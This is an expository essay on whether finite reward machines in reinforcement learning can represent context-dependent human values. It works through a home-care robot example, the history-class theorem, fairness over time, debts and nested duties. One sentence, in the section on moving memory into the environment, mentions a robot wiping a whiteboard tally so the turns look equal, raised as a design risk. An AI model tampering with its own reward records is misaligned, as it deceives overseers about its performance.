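# Can context-dependent human values be captured by finite reward automata?

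## Reward machines and what it would mean for one to capture values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from numerical feedback called reward. One way to specify that reward is with a reward machine, a finite automaton that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. Its inputs are events in the program's surroundings, and its output is the reward the program receives. Because the machine's state can change, the same act can earn a reward on one occasion and a penalty on another. Human values shift with circumstances in a similar way. Most people would object to a carer walking into their bedroom unasked, but would object just as strongly if the carer heard them fall and stayed outside. The open question is whether a finite number of states can capture all such shifts or only the simple ones.

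*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) refined the definition. The idea that a reward might depend on everything an agent has done so far is older, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) traces it to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. The 2018 paper aimed to help agents learn tasks faster, and its running example is a robot that fetches coffee in a grid of offices without stepping on the decorations. None of this work was intended to model ethics.

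### Rewards with and without memory

The agent is whatever does the choosing, here a robot or its software. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

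$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward once more per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

Most algorithms in the field need a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the latest transition $(s, a, s')$ and not on earlier history. History here means the sequence of states and actions, or of the event labels read off them, up to the present step. The designer can make a reward Markovian by including the relevant facts about history in the state. For example, if the state records that a fall alarm has sounded and nobody has given the all-clear, a reward that depends on that fact is Markovian. If the state holds only the robot's position and whether the door is shut, it can be identical before and after the alarm, so the reward also depends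 on a memory of earlier events, which a reward machine provides.

In its simple form a reward machine is a tuple

$$\mathcal{R} = (U, u_0, \Sigma, \delta, \rho).$$

$U$ is a finite set of machine states, and the machine starts in $u_0$. $\Sigma$ is a finite set of labels, such as "alarm", for events that can happen at a step. The transition function $\delta : U \times \Sigma \to U$ gives the next machine state, and $\rho : U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward. Published definitions differ slightly. The general version in Toro Icarte and colleagues outputs a reward function of $(s, a, s')$ instead of a number and adds terminal states that end the task. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, also allows an output of minus infinity, which forbids an event outright.

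The labelling function $L$ takes a transition $(s, a, s')$ and returns a label from $\Sigma$. Each label is the set of events that occur in that step, so three kinds of event make eight possible labels. Designers usually write $L$ by hand, but it can also be learned from data. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labelling function and the machine's transitions together from records of an agent's behaviour.

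### A home-care robot

Take a robot that looks after an elderly person at home, and two values, safety and privacy. An unasked entry to the bedroom scores +1 on safety, since the robot can check that all is well, and −1 on privacy. In ordinary times safety has a weight of 0.3 and privacy 0.7, so the entry is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4.$$

After a fall alarm, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the same entry is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$. Staying outside is worth 0 in both cases.

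The numbers are invented, but their form is common. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, represent a person's value system this way, as weights that sum to 1 on a list of rewards, one per value. The conflict between privacy and safety is also real. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, a review of technology in elder care, reports the view that intrusions on privacy are justified when the alternative is a risk to someone's safety. It also found that older adults and professional carers associated privacy with cameras and hardly discussed it with regard to robots, so the weight of 0.7 should not be read as a finding about what people want.

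No single pair of weights gives both answers. If safety has weight $w$ and privacy $1 - w$, an entry is worth $2w - 1$, which is positive when $w$ is above one half and negative when it is below. A robot with fixed weights therefore either goes in whenever it can or stays outside even when the person is lying on the floor. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a broader philosophical objection to a system that ranks ethical values in one fixed order. It objects that such a ranking makes their relative importance uniform across situations, which contradicts the received wisdom in metanormative theory, the study of what reasons and values are. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) makes a similar point from engineering. It argues that combining several objectives into one score works only if they are measurable, commensurable, stable across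 contexts and can legitimately be traded off against each other.

A reward machine with two states, "ordinary" and "emergency", removes the problem of stability. The label "alarm" moves the machine from ordinary to emergency, "all-clear" moves it back, and every other label leaves the state unchanged. The label "entry" gives a reward of −0.4 in the ordinary state and +0.8 in the emergency state, and all other labels give 0.

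| Step | Event label | Machine state before | Reward | Machine state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | ordinary | 0 | ordinary |
| 1 | entry | ordinary | −0.4 | ordinary |
| 2 | alarm | ordinary | 0 | emergency |
| 3 | entry | emergency | +0.8 | emergency |
| 4 | all-clear | emergency | 0 | ordinary |
| 5 | entry | ordinary | −0.4 | ordinary |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted total is about −0.01. A robot that had gone in only at step 3 would have earned about 0.58.

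The reward at each step depends on the machine's state before that step. If the robot crosses the threshold just as the alarm sounds, the label is {alarm, entry}, but the machine is still in its ordinary state. The robot therefore receives a penalty of 0.4 for entering, unless the designer has written a separate reward for that combined label. This case is minor, but a designer has to settle many like it one by one.

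The weighted sum also fails one of Zhou and colleagues' conditions. They hold that other benefits should not make some breaches, such as leaking private data, acceptable, but any weighted sum allows this if the other benefits are large enough. A reward machine does not have to use weights, though. It could output minus infinity for "bedroom footage sent to a stranger" in every machine state, which would rule the act out.

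### Putting the machine and the world together

The rewards in the table are not Markovian in the robot's own surroundings, since steps 1 and 3 can involve exactly the same movement through the same door. They become Markovian once the agent treats the pair $(s, u)$, environment state and machine state together, as its state. The pairs evolve according to

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

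which means that the world moves as it did before and the machine follows along without any randomness of its own. The reward for the step is $\rho(u, L(s,a,s'))$, and everything in that expression belongs to the latest transition between pairs. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected discounted return under either description, so any standard learning algorithm will run on the combined problem, usually called the product. The price is size. A flat with 200 environment states and a machine with two states make 400 pairs. The robot must also know which state the machine is in, because a policy that sees only the door cannot tell an entry worth −0.4 from one worth +0.8.

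This construction depends heavily on the labelling function. If the fall detector misses a fall, the machine stays in its ordinary state and keeps penalising the entry that the person needs. To label an entry "unasked", someone also has to decide whether a groan or a standing instruction from last month counts as asking, and the machine takes that decision as given. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes a related planner, tested on a mobile robot, in which the context fixes a strict order of priority among objectives. It has the same dependence, since it treats the contexts and their orderings as known or as something to infer from expert data, and the paper acknowledges that choosing them is partly an ethical matter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who use fixed weights for each group of people, suggest "selecting distinct value systems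 under identifiable conditions" as future work, which the two-state machine does if someone can identify the conditions.

### Three senses of "capture"

Suppose the person in the flat has a true pattern of values, and that it can be written as a reward for each step given the history so far. The second assumption is generous. A reward machine might match that pattern in three different ways.

The most demanding standard, capture of rewards, requires a machine to output the right reward after every possible history. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) distinguishes this from a weaker standard. Two machines are input-output equivalent if they produce the same rewards for every sequence of labels, and policy-equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in a given environment. Input-output equivalence guarantees policy-equivalence,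 but not the reverse. For example, in a flat where the alarm is not connected, a one-state machine that always subtracts 0.4 for an entry leads to the same behaviour as the two-state machine, but the two lead to different behaviour once the alarm is connected.

To capture rankings, a machine only has to order policies correctly from best to worst. Multiplying every reward by ten preserves this order, but smaller changes can alter it. Suppose a robot has five ordinary chances to enter the bedroom in a day and one chance after an alarm, and ignore discounting. Under the true rewards, a robot that enters only after the alarm earns 0.8, one that never enters earns 0, and one that always enters earns $5 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = -1.2$. If the machine instead gives a reward of $-0.1$ for each ordinary entry, entering only after the alarm is still best, at 0.8, but always entering now earns 0.3 and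 is wrongly ranked above never entering.

That matters because training often stops short of the best policy. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives this as a reason to judge ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies they can express. It compares 17 formalisms and finds that reward machines can express tasks that several others, including temporal logic formulas, cannot, and that each of those others can express tasks that reward machines cannot.

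Some of the failures have nothing to do with memory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if a mixture of actions is optimal then so is each action in it. The product of a reward machine and its environment has a Markovian reward, so the same limit applies to reward machines. If a person wants the robot to choose at random which of two residents to help first, no reward machine can make that the only optimal behaviour, however many states it has, unless "toss a coin" is itself one of the robot's actions. This is a fair objection to using reward machines to capture human values, but it should not count as evidence that values need infinite memory, because adding states would not fix the problem.

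The least demanding standard is capture of behaviour, which requires the robot to do roughly what the person wants over a task with a fixed horizon, the number of steps over which the agent acts and is judged. How we define "roughly" can change whether a reward meets this standard. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express. For acceptable policies they consider a strict test, under which all of them must be exactly optimal, and a looser one, under which they need only be near-optimal and better than every unacceptable policy. In one of their examples, adapted to the flat, the robot may leave the hall light on at night, or the kitchen light, or neither, but not both. If all three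 permitted policies must be exactly optimal, neither light can carry a penalty, so leaving both on is equally good. Under the looser test, a small penalty per light is enough, because the threshold for near-optimal can be set to allow one light but not two.

However, a low average loss can hide a serious failure. Suppose the alarm sounds in one week out of 200, and the robot needs to enter once that week. A one-state machine that always keeps the robot outside loses 0.8 in that week and nothing in the others, which averages 0.004 a week. The machine fails in the one week for which the family bought the robot, yet it is an excellent approximation by average reward.

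People on both sides often confuse these senses. A critic describes a history after which no finite machine would give the right reward, and concludes that a robot with such a machine will behave badly, although the history might take a century to arise. A defender shows a robot behaving well for a week and concludes that its reward machine contains the owner's values, although many different machines would have produced the same behavior. Both conclusions need a further argument about which histories will occur and how serious an error in them would be.

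There are three separate arguments that no reward machine can capture human values. First, the right response may depend on a history of unlimited length, such as a running balance of favours owed and returned, which a finite set of states cannot track without a counter or a stack. Second, the right response may depend on a context that nobody listed in advance, so the machine has no event label for it and cannot respond to it. Third, the person's values may change while the machine's transitions and rewards stay as the designer set them. The first argument is much weaker when a task has a last step, but an unlisted context can arise soon after a robot starts work.

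## Which dependence on the past a finite machine can hold

The home-care robot's two-state machine can handle histories of any length. If an alarm sounded ten thousand steps ago and nobody has given the all-clear, the machine is still in its emergency state and an entry still receives a reward of +0.8. A finite machine fails when it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of differences in the past that still matter, and a theorem from the 1950s gives an exact test for this.

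### The history-class test

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the theorem for languages, which are sets of label sequences. It gives the condition under which a finite automaton can recognise a language, which is then called regular. Rewards need a slightly different version because a reward machine outputs a number at every step rather than a single yes or no. Automata theorists call a finite machine with an output at every step a Mealy machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that simple reward machines are Mealy machines apart from their terminal states. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) states the theorem for both languages and Mealy machines.

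Write $r(h)$ for the reward that a person's true values assign to the last step of a history $h$ of event labels, and $hw$ for $h$ followed by further labels $w$. Two histories $u$ and $v$ belong to the same history class if

$$r(uw) = r(vw) \quad \text{for every continuation } w \text{ of at least one label.}$$

Rewards already received do not affect which class a history is in. "Alarm" and "alarm, entry" are in the same class because every later event earns the same reward after both, even though the last step earned 0 in one case and +0.8 in the other.

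The theorem is that some reward machine gives the right reward after every history if and only if there are finitely many history classes. The smallest such machine has exactly one state per class.

Suppose a machine with $n$ states gives the right rewards. Any two histories that leave it in the same state earn the same rewards from then on, whatever happens next, so they belong to the same class. There are therefore at most $n$ classes.

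Conversely, suppose there are finitely many classes, and let each one be a machine state. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. On label $\sigma$, it moves from the class of $h$ to the class of $h\sigma$ and outputs the reward $r(h\sigma)$. The next state and reward don't depend on which member of the class we choose. If $u$ and $v$ are in the same class, then $r(u\sigma) = r(v\sigma)$, since $\sigma$ is itself a continuation. And $u\sigma$ and $v\sigma$ are in the same class, since following them with $w$ is the same as following $u$ and $v$ with $\sigma w$.

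In the robot's case, histories fall into two classes, those in which no all-clear has followed the latest alarm and all the others. The single label "entry" separates them.

Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, uses a coffee machine as an example of this kind of regularity. A user can add water, insert a pod, press the button or clean the machine, in any order and as often as they like. Adding water twice has the same effect as adding it once. Pressing the button without both water and a pod breaks the machine irreparably. Once coffee is made, any action except cleaning also breaks it. A sequence of actions can be any length, but it always leaves the machine in one of six states: empty, water only, pod only, both, coffee made, or broken.

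The test concerns capture of rewards, so a value that fails it may still allow a finite machine that leads to the right behaviour.

### Rules that pass

If the robot promises to phone the resident's daughter, two states are enough to record whether the promise is still open, however long ago the robot made it. Penalising a broken promise is harder if the promise has no deadline, because there is no step at which the robot has definitely broken it. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) deals with a similar problem in a boat-racing game, where the designer wants the boat to finish eventually. An ordinary reward machine cannot express that requirement directly, so the paper makes the discounted rewards conditional on whether the whole, possibly endless, run satisfies it. Adding states would not solve the problem with the promise, but the designer could set a deadline or give a small penalty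 for every step on which the promise stays open.

Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only when an agent has failed in another duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it finds the cabinet not full, ought to place an order next. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) says that its method, which trains an agent under a supervisor that reasons about norms, may fail to capture such obligations, and suggests graded penalties. In the cabinet example, a reward machine can impose these penalties with two states, "stocked" and "order due". The label "cabinet not full" brings a penalty of 1 and moves the machine to "order due", where every step brings a further penalty of 0.5 until the label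 "order placed" moves it back.

A single stored fact can change which behaviour is best. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also simulate a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital and may fly over a playground only if it visits a checkpoint. A policy that avoids the playground has an expected utility just below 120, and one that visits the checkpoint scores below 40. The checkpoint policy does badly, they explain, because it cannot change after the visit. If the drone could take the faster northern route from then on, visiting the checkpoint would be better.

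Who caused a past event can also matter. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. An agent driving the tram can make it late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, and then speed legally. Alcaraz addresses this by marking the agent as responsible for the exception and carrying that mark forward to later steps. In the flat, a robot that knocks over the fall sensor would need a third machine state, "alarm of its own making", in which an entry still carries a penalty of 0.4. Storing the mark is easier than assigning it, which requires Alcaraz to check whether another available action would have made the exception less likely.

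Some rules require the machine to count. Suppose the resident says that after three false alarms the robot must ask through the door before it comes in. The label "false alarm" marks the moment when someone establishes that nothing was wrong, and "all-clear" marks the end of a real emergency. In the table, O stands for ordinary times, E stands for an unresolved alarm, and the number is how many false alarms there have been so far, with 3 for three or more.

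| State | Reward for unasked entry | Reward for entry after asking | "Alarm" leads to | "False alarm" leads to | "All-clear" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | −0.4 | 0 | E0 | O0 | O0 |
| O1 | −0.4 | 0 | E1 | O1 | O1 |
| O2 | −0.4 | 0 | E2 | O2 | O2 |
| O3 | −0.4 | 0 | E3 | O3 | O3 |
| E0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | E0 | O1 | O0 |
| E1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | E1 | O2 | O1 |
| E2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | E2 | O3 | O2 |
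| E3 | −0.4 | +0.8 | E3 | O3 | O3 |

All other labels earn 0, and neither kind of entry changes the state. No two of the eight states can merge. For example, O0 and O1 have identical rewards, but after two more false alarms and then a fresh alarm, an entry without asking earns +0.8 if the machine started in O0 and −0.4 if it started in O1. If the robot could not ask, there would be no "entry after asking" label, so O3 and E3 would merge and seven states would be enough.

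The machine is in the same state after three false alarms as after three hundred, however long ago they happened. A finite machine can also keep track of a weekly duty. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) study decisions that must be assessed every $p$ steps, and observe that a counter that resets every $p$ steps is enough memory for the timing. A robot that should change the sheets every seventh day needs seven states. It moves to the next state each midnight, and is in the same state on day 7 as on day 7,000.

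Any reward that depends only on the current label and the last $k$ labels before it also passes, because there are finitely many sequences of length $k$ or less. Finite can still be very large, though. The false-alarm rule uses six labels, if we count "nothing", and with $k = 10$ the number of sequences is

$$1 + 6 + 6^2 + \cdots + 6^{10} = 72{,}559{,}411.$$

With the flat's 200 environment states, that makes about 14.5 billion pairs. For most rules, a designer could merge nearly all of them, but the theorem guarantees only that a machine exists, not that a person or a learning algorithm can use it. The false-alarm rule, by contrast, needs only eight states, but no fixed $k$ is large enough for it, since the third false alarm may have happened $k + 1$ steps ago.

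Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the same boundary using regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. A reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if it depends only on which of a finite set of these patterns the history matches.

### Several values in one machine

A resident may want to adjust the balance between safety and privacy after the designer has finished the machine. This is difficult if the machine outputs a single reward, such as −0.4, because the resident can't tell how much of it came from each value. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduce multi-objective reward machines, which output a separate reward for each objective. The designer writes one machine per objective. The combined machine's state is the list of their current states,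 and its output is the list of their rewards. A utility function then turns the total reward for each objective into one overall number, for instance by a weighted sum.

Suppose the safety machine gives a reward of 0.3 for entering unasked in ordinary times and 0.9 after an alarm, while the privacy machine gives −0.7 and −0.1. With equal weights, the sums are −0.4 and +0.8, as before. A resident who cares twice as much about privacy can double the privacy weight, which gives $0.3 - 1.4 = -1.1$ in ordinary times and $0.9 - 0.2 = +0.7$ after an alarm. The second sum is still positive, so the robot should still come in when she falls. The weights only need to reflect how much she values privacy overall, because the two machines already account for context.

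Two machines with two states each have four possible combinations of states, but only two can occur here because both machines follow the same alarm. Aronis and colleagues leave out combinations that no history can reach. They also merge states that lead to identical future rewards, which applies the history-class test to an existing machine. Combining machines adds no new kind of memory, since the product of finitely many finite machines is finite. If safety and privacy each pass the test, so does every weighted sum of them.

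An agent can need more memory to choose its actions than a reward machine needs to compute its rewards. In one of Aronis and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves around a grid with two buttons, $a$ and $b$. Completing the sequence $abb$ gives a reward on the first objective and ends the task, while each completion of $baa$ gives a reward on the second. Each additional round of $baa$ increases the total reward on the second objective but delays the reward on the first, so "five rounds, then finish" and "six rounds, then finish" are both among the best compromises. But the machine is in the same state after the fifth round as after the sixth, so the agent has to keep count in some other way. Combining the objectives in a weighted sum with fixed weights removes this problem, because the agent then has a single Markovian reward on pairs of environment state and machine state.

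### A rule that fails: equal turns

Two residents, A and B, take turns choosing the evening's music, and the robot manages the turns. Each evening is labeled A or B, for whoever chose. Suppose the true reward for an evening is 1 if A and B have had the same number of turns by the end of it, and 0 otherwise.

The histories $A^i$ and $A^j$, in which A chooses $i$ and $j$ times in a row, belong to different classes whenever $i$ and $j$ are different and both at least 1. If B then chooses $i$ times, the turns are equal after $A^i B^i$ and the last step earns 1, but they are unequal after $A^j B^i$ and it earns 0. The continuation $B^i$ therefore separates the two histories. Since this holds for every such pair, $A, AA, AAA, \ldots$ fall into infinitely many classes, and no reward machine gives the right reward after every history.

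The argument also limits how long a machine can run without a mistake. A machine with $n$ states must end up in the same state after two of the $n + 1$ histories $A, A^2, \ldots, A^{n+1}$, say $A^i$ and $A^j$ with $i < j$. After $i$ further turns for B, the machine gives the same final reward in both cases, which is wrong in one of them. The longer history then has at most $(n + 1) + n$ steps. A machine with 1,000 states therefore makes a mistake on some sequence of at most 2,001 evenings.

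Toro Icarte and colleagues concede the general point in their journal paper. They say that a reward machine cannot, for example, count how many times the agent has reached a state, and they leave the external memory this would require to future work. A reward machine can still count to a fixed number, as the false-alarm rule does when it counts to three and the weekly rule does when it counts to seven and starts again. Equal turns has no such limit, because any two different leads, such as 100 and 101, call for different responses. If the residents agreed to abandon the scheme for good as soon as either was four turns ahead, eight states would be enough: seven for leads from three in A's favour to three in B's, and one for "abandoned".

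The equal-turns reward takes only two values, but a finite machine still cannot compute it. Alamdari and colleagues prove a version of the test for functions that measure how well each person is doing after a given history. Such a function can be computed from the current state and a finite memory if and only if it takes finitely many values and the histories that lead to each value form a regular language. A running total of each person's turns fails the first condition. The equal-turns reward meets the first but fails the second, because the histories with equal turns do not form a regular language.

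Despite the proof, a robot with a finite machine can still treat A and B fairly if it decides whose turn it is. Its best policy is then to let the residents take turns choosing, which produces a reward of 1 every second evening. A machine with four states ("level", "A one ahead", "B one ahead" and "further apart") is enough to teach the robot this policy, provided that the machine gives a reward of 1 for each return to level and nothing once the residents are further apart. Larger leads matter when the robot does not control the turns. If B spends three months in hospital while A chooses every night, a machine that uses one state for all large leads cannot detect when B has caught up.

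### Moving the memory into the environment

If a whiteboard in the kitchen keeps a tally for each resident, and the environment state $s$ includes those tallies, then $s'$ includes the new ones. The equal-turns reward then depends only on the latest transition $(s, a, s')$, which makes it Markovian. A reward machine with one state, and so no memory of the past, can express any Markovian reward, including this one. Without the tallies in the environment state, no finite reward machine could express the equal-turns rule.

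The whiteboard still has to store the memory. To keep the score forever, it would need room for every possible lead, which would take infinitely many environment states. But Toro Icarte and colleagues define the environment's set of states as finite.

A claim that some value needs unlimited memory is therefore incomplete without an account of what the environment state records. A critic can always leave the relevant facts out of the state and a defender can always include them, but neither choice reveals much about the value. A fairer method is to count history classes over events and compare that number with the number of pairs of environment state and machine state. If there are infinitely many classes but finitely many pairs, some pair must represent histories that the value treats differently, whether the designer puts the memory in the environment state or the machine.

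Where the record is kept can still matter for other reasons. A robot that can reach the whiteboard can wipe it and make the turns look equal. It can't change the machine's transitions through its actions in the flat, but it may still be able to trigger misleading labels.

A ledger is often still practical. Alamdari and colleagues note that a policy may not run long enough to exhaust its memory, and they store running totals in their simulations of fair allocation. Over three years of evenings, or 1,095 turns, the lead recorded on the whiteboard can take at most 2,191 values, from 1,095 in A's favour to 1,095 in B's.

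## Values that keep accounts without limit

The equal-turns rule is an invented example, and a defender of reward machines could reply that nobody cares so exactly about an evening's music. The argument from unlimited history must therefore be based on values that people really hold. Its premise is that some human values depend on a running total, such as what one person owes another, or on commitments nested inside other commitments, with no limit on the total or the depth of nesting. Any two different totals or nestings require different rewards after some continuation. Histories therefore fall into infinitely many history classes, and no reward machine gives the right reward after all of them.

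The argument fails without the premise about continuations. For example, the number of days a robot has worked has no limit, but seven states are enough to reward it for changing the sheets once a week. A value can also depend on a total that the machine never has to store. If the resident wants the robot to post as many letters as possible, a one-state machine can give a reward of 1 per letter, because the agent's return is the sum of its rewards. An unlimited total is a problem only when a later reward depends on it.

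### Fairness over time

Researchers have worked out the argument most fully for fairness between people who receive something repeatedly. Alamdari and colleagues start with two ways of sending 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. Under one plan, A receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 either way, but the first plan leaves B without vaccines for the first two months.

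They describe the difference with a status function, which takes a history and returns one number for each person or country, here the number of vaccines received so far. An aggregation function turns those numbers into a fairness score. They distinguish four kinds of fairness by when the assessment happens. Suppose the score at each assessment is the negative of the gap between the two countries' vaccine totals, and we add up the scores.

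| Kind of fairness | When the assessment takes place | A first, then B | Equal shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | every two months | −40,000 | 0 |
| Anytime | at every step, here monthly | −80,000 | 0 |
| Bounded | when a chosen condition holds, here once 60,000 vaccines have arrived | −20,000 | 0 |

COVAX, the international programme that allocated COVID vaccines, is a real counterpart to the example. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and Alamdari and colleagues point out that its allocation algorithm took past allocations as an input.

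They call a status function value-regular if it has finitely many values and the histories leading to each value form a regular language. This is their test for whether a finite memory can track the status. The conditions are sufficient because each value then has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories leading to it. The memory runs all these automata in parallel, and the one that accepts gives the current status. The conditions are also necessary. If a finite memory tracks the status, there are finitely many pairs of environment state and memory state, so the status has finitely many values. Those pairs can serve as the states of an automaton that accepts the histories leading to any given value.

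A tally of vaccines in a programme with no final shipment is not value-regular, and neither is the running total of turns. But the theorems concern the status, and the reward may need less memory. Suppose the true reward is 1 on every evening by which both residents have chosen the music at least once. The tally of turns still grows forever, but computing the reward takes only four states: "neither", "only A", "only B" and "both". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that standard learning methods need only the final score, not the status behind it, to be Markovian. To show that fairness needs unlimited memory, a critic has to show that the score keeps depending on the tally however large the tally grows, as it does when fairness means equal turns.

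Alamdari and colleagues also ran simulations to compare ways of remembering. In one, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server gives it to one of five customers, each of whom is at the counter with probability 0.8. A doughnut given to an absent customer goes to waste and earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log(u_i + 1),$$

where $u_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has had so far. This is the logarithm of a measure called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's shares together (here with 1 added to each) and so favours equality. With two customers and ten doughnuts, an even split gives $6 \times 6 = 36$, while nine and one gives $10 \times 2 = 20$.

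| Memory design | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Full | every customer's total |
| Min | how far each customer is ahead of whoever has the fewest |
| Reset | every total, returned to zero whenever all are equal |
| RNN | whatever a recurrent neural network learns to retain |
| FairQCM | the same totals as Full, with extra training on imagined totals |

After each real step, FairQCM calculates what the reward would have been if the totals had been different, and also trains on those cases. It achieved the highest Nash welfare of the learned policies. The neural network did better than some of the other designs and learned sooner to avoid waste. FairQCM stored nothing that Full did not, so its advantage came from training rather than memory. But it also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences where Full used 64, so the imagined totals may not explain the whole advantage.

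In the other simulation, a bank makes loans over 40 steps to four applicants in two groups. One group starts with a 50% chance of repaying and the other with 90%. The fairness score is the negative of the gap between the two groups' loan counts, and the bank must also make a profit of at least 10%. FairQCM, which stored only the gap, as Min did, again came first. Every method met the profit target.

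The horizon keeps both problems finite. The gap in lending can take at most 81 values, from 40 loans in one group's favour to 40 in the other's. The doughnut totals are much harder to store because they have 96,560,646 possible combinations over 100 steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) observes that under perfect memory the number of states grows without bound as the horizon lengthens. Neither simulation is evidence that people want fairness of this kind, because the researchers chose the scores.

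### Debts, gratitude and desert

Compensation is a stronger example than music of a value that needs unlimited memory. Suppose the robot sometimes breaks the resident's cups and owes her a new one for each. Replacing a cup earns +1 if the robot owes one and 0 if it does not. If the robot replaces $i + 1$ cups, the last replacement earns 0 after $i$ breakages but +1 after any larger number $j$. An exact reward machine would therefore need a different state for every number of breakages, which is impossible because it has only finitely many states.

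The difficulty arises because debts accumulate, not because compensation is proportional to harm. If the robot always settles one debt before it can incur another, the machine needs only a state for "nothing owed" and one for each size of harm. The sizes have to come from a finite list because the machine has finitely many event labels. A designer who wants exact sums of money has to encode each sum as a sequence of digits.

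Gratitude seems to need less memory. If a neighbour has often driven someone to hospital, it is hard to think of any later event after which 40 lifts would call for a different response from 41. Most people would think she was wrong to treat the friendship like a loan if she started counting. A few levels of gratitude are probably enough.

Judging what people deserve sometimes takes only a short record and sometimes takes one that keeps growing. David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* contrasts two views of a just distribution. On one, justice depends only on the proportions between people's shares, which can be computed from the amounts. On the other, it depends on whether people deserve their shares through their actions or characters, which the amounts alone can't settle. The second view requires a record of conduct, which may be short. Two states are enough to record whether a daughter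 cared for her mother while her brother did not. But if each worker deserves pay for every hour worked, the record must count unpaid hours, which can accumulate without limit, like the broken cups.

### Duties interrupted by duties

Suppose the robot is making lunch when the phone rings, and the resident spills hot tea while the robot is taking a message. It should deal with the tea, then finish the message, then go back to lunch. If any interruption can be interrupted, the machine needs a stack, which is a list of unfinished duties from which it takes the most recent first.

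*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. In the paper's example, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and must leave by the same path in reverse. Each step on the way in puts a direction on the stack, and each step on the way out must be the opposite of the direction on top. No finite reward machine can check this for paths of every length. If one agent has gone up $i$ times and another has gone up a different number of times, $j$, then $i$ steps down complete the return journey only for the first agent.

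If there is a limit to the depth, a finite machine is enough. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, study nested brackets, which have the same structure as interrupted duties: an opening bracket starts a duty, the matching bracket finishes it, and each kind of duty has its own kind of bracket. When at most $m$ brackets can be open at once, an automaton can have one state for every possible list of open brackets. For five kinds of duty and a depth of three, that makes

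$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + 5^3 = 156$$

states. A depth of ten takes 12,207,031, which sounds like a great deal of memory, but 24 bits are enough to tell that many states apart. Hewitt and colleagues prove that a recurrent neural network can handle $k$ kinds of bracket with a number of units proportional to $m \log k$, and that no method can do substantially better. They also report that clauses in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in human language.

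Interruptions are common at work. *Time is of the essence*, a study of hospital doctors in training, recorded 968 of them in 366 hours. The doctors never finished 36 of the interrupted tasks. In one type of case, a cardiac arrest called a doctor away from counselling a patient. These figures do not count interruptions within interruptions, so they do not show how deeply duties nest.

Psychologists have also questioned whether people keep a stack in their heads. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that suspended goals fade like other memories and that people need a cue to retrieve them. When people have to resume tasks in reverse order, they can often work out the order from their surroundings. A half-made sandwich, for example, would remind a cook about lunch. A related paper, also titled *Memory for Goals*, concludes that a stack model would predict stronger memory for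 goals and more precise ordering than people actually show. This is good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about duty, because the doctor who forgets the counselling session still owes it to the patient.

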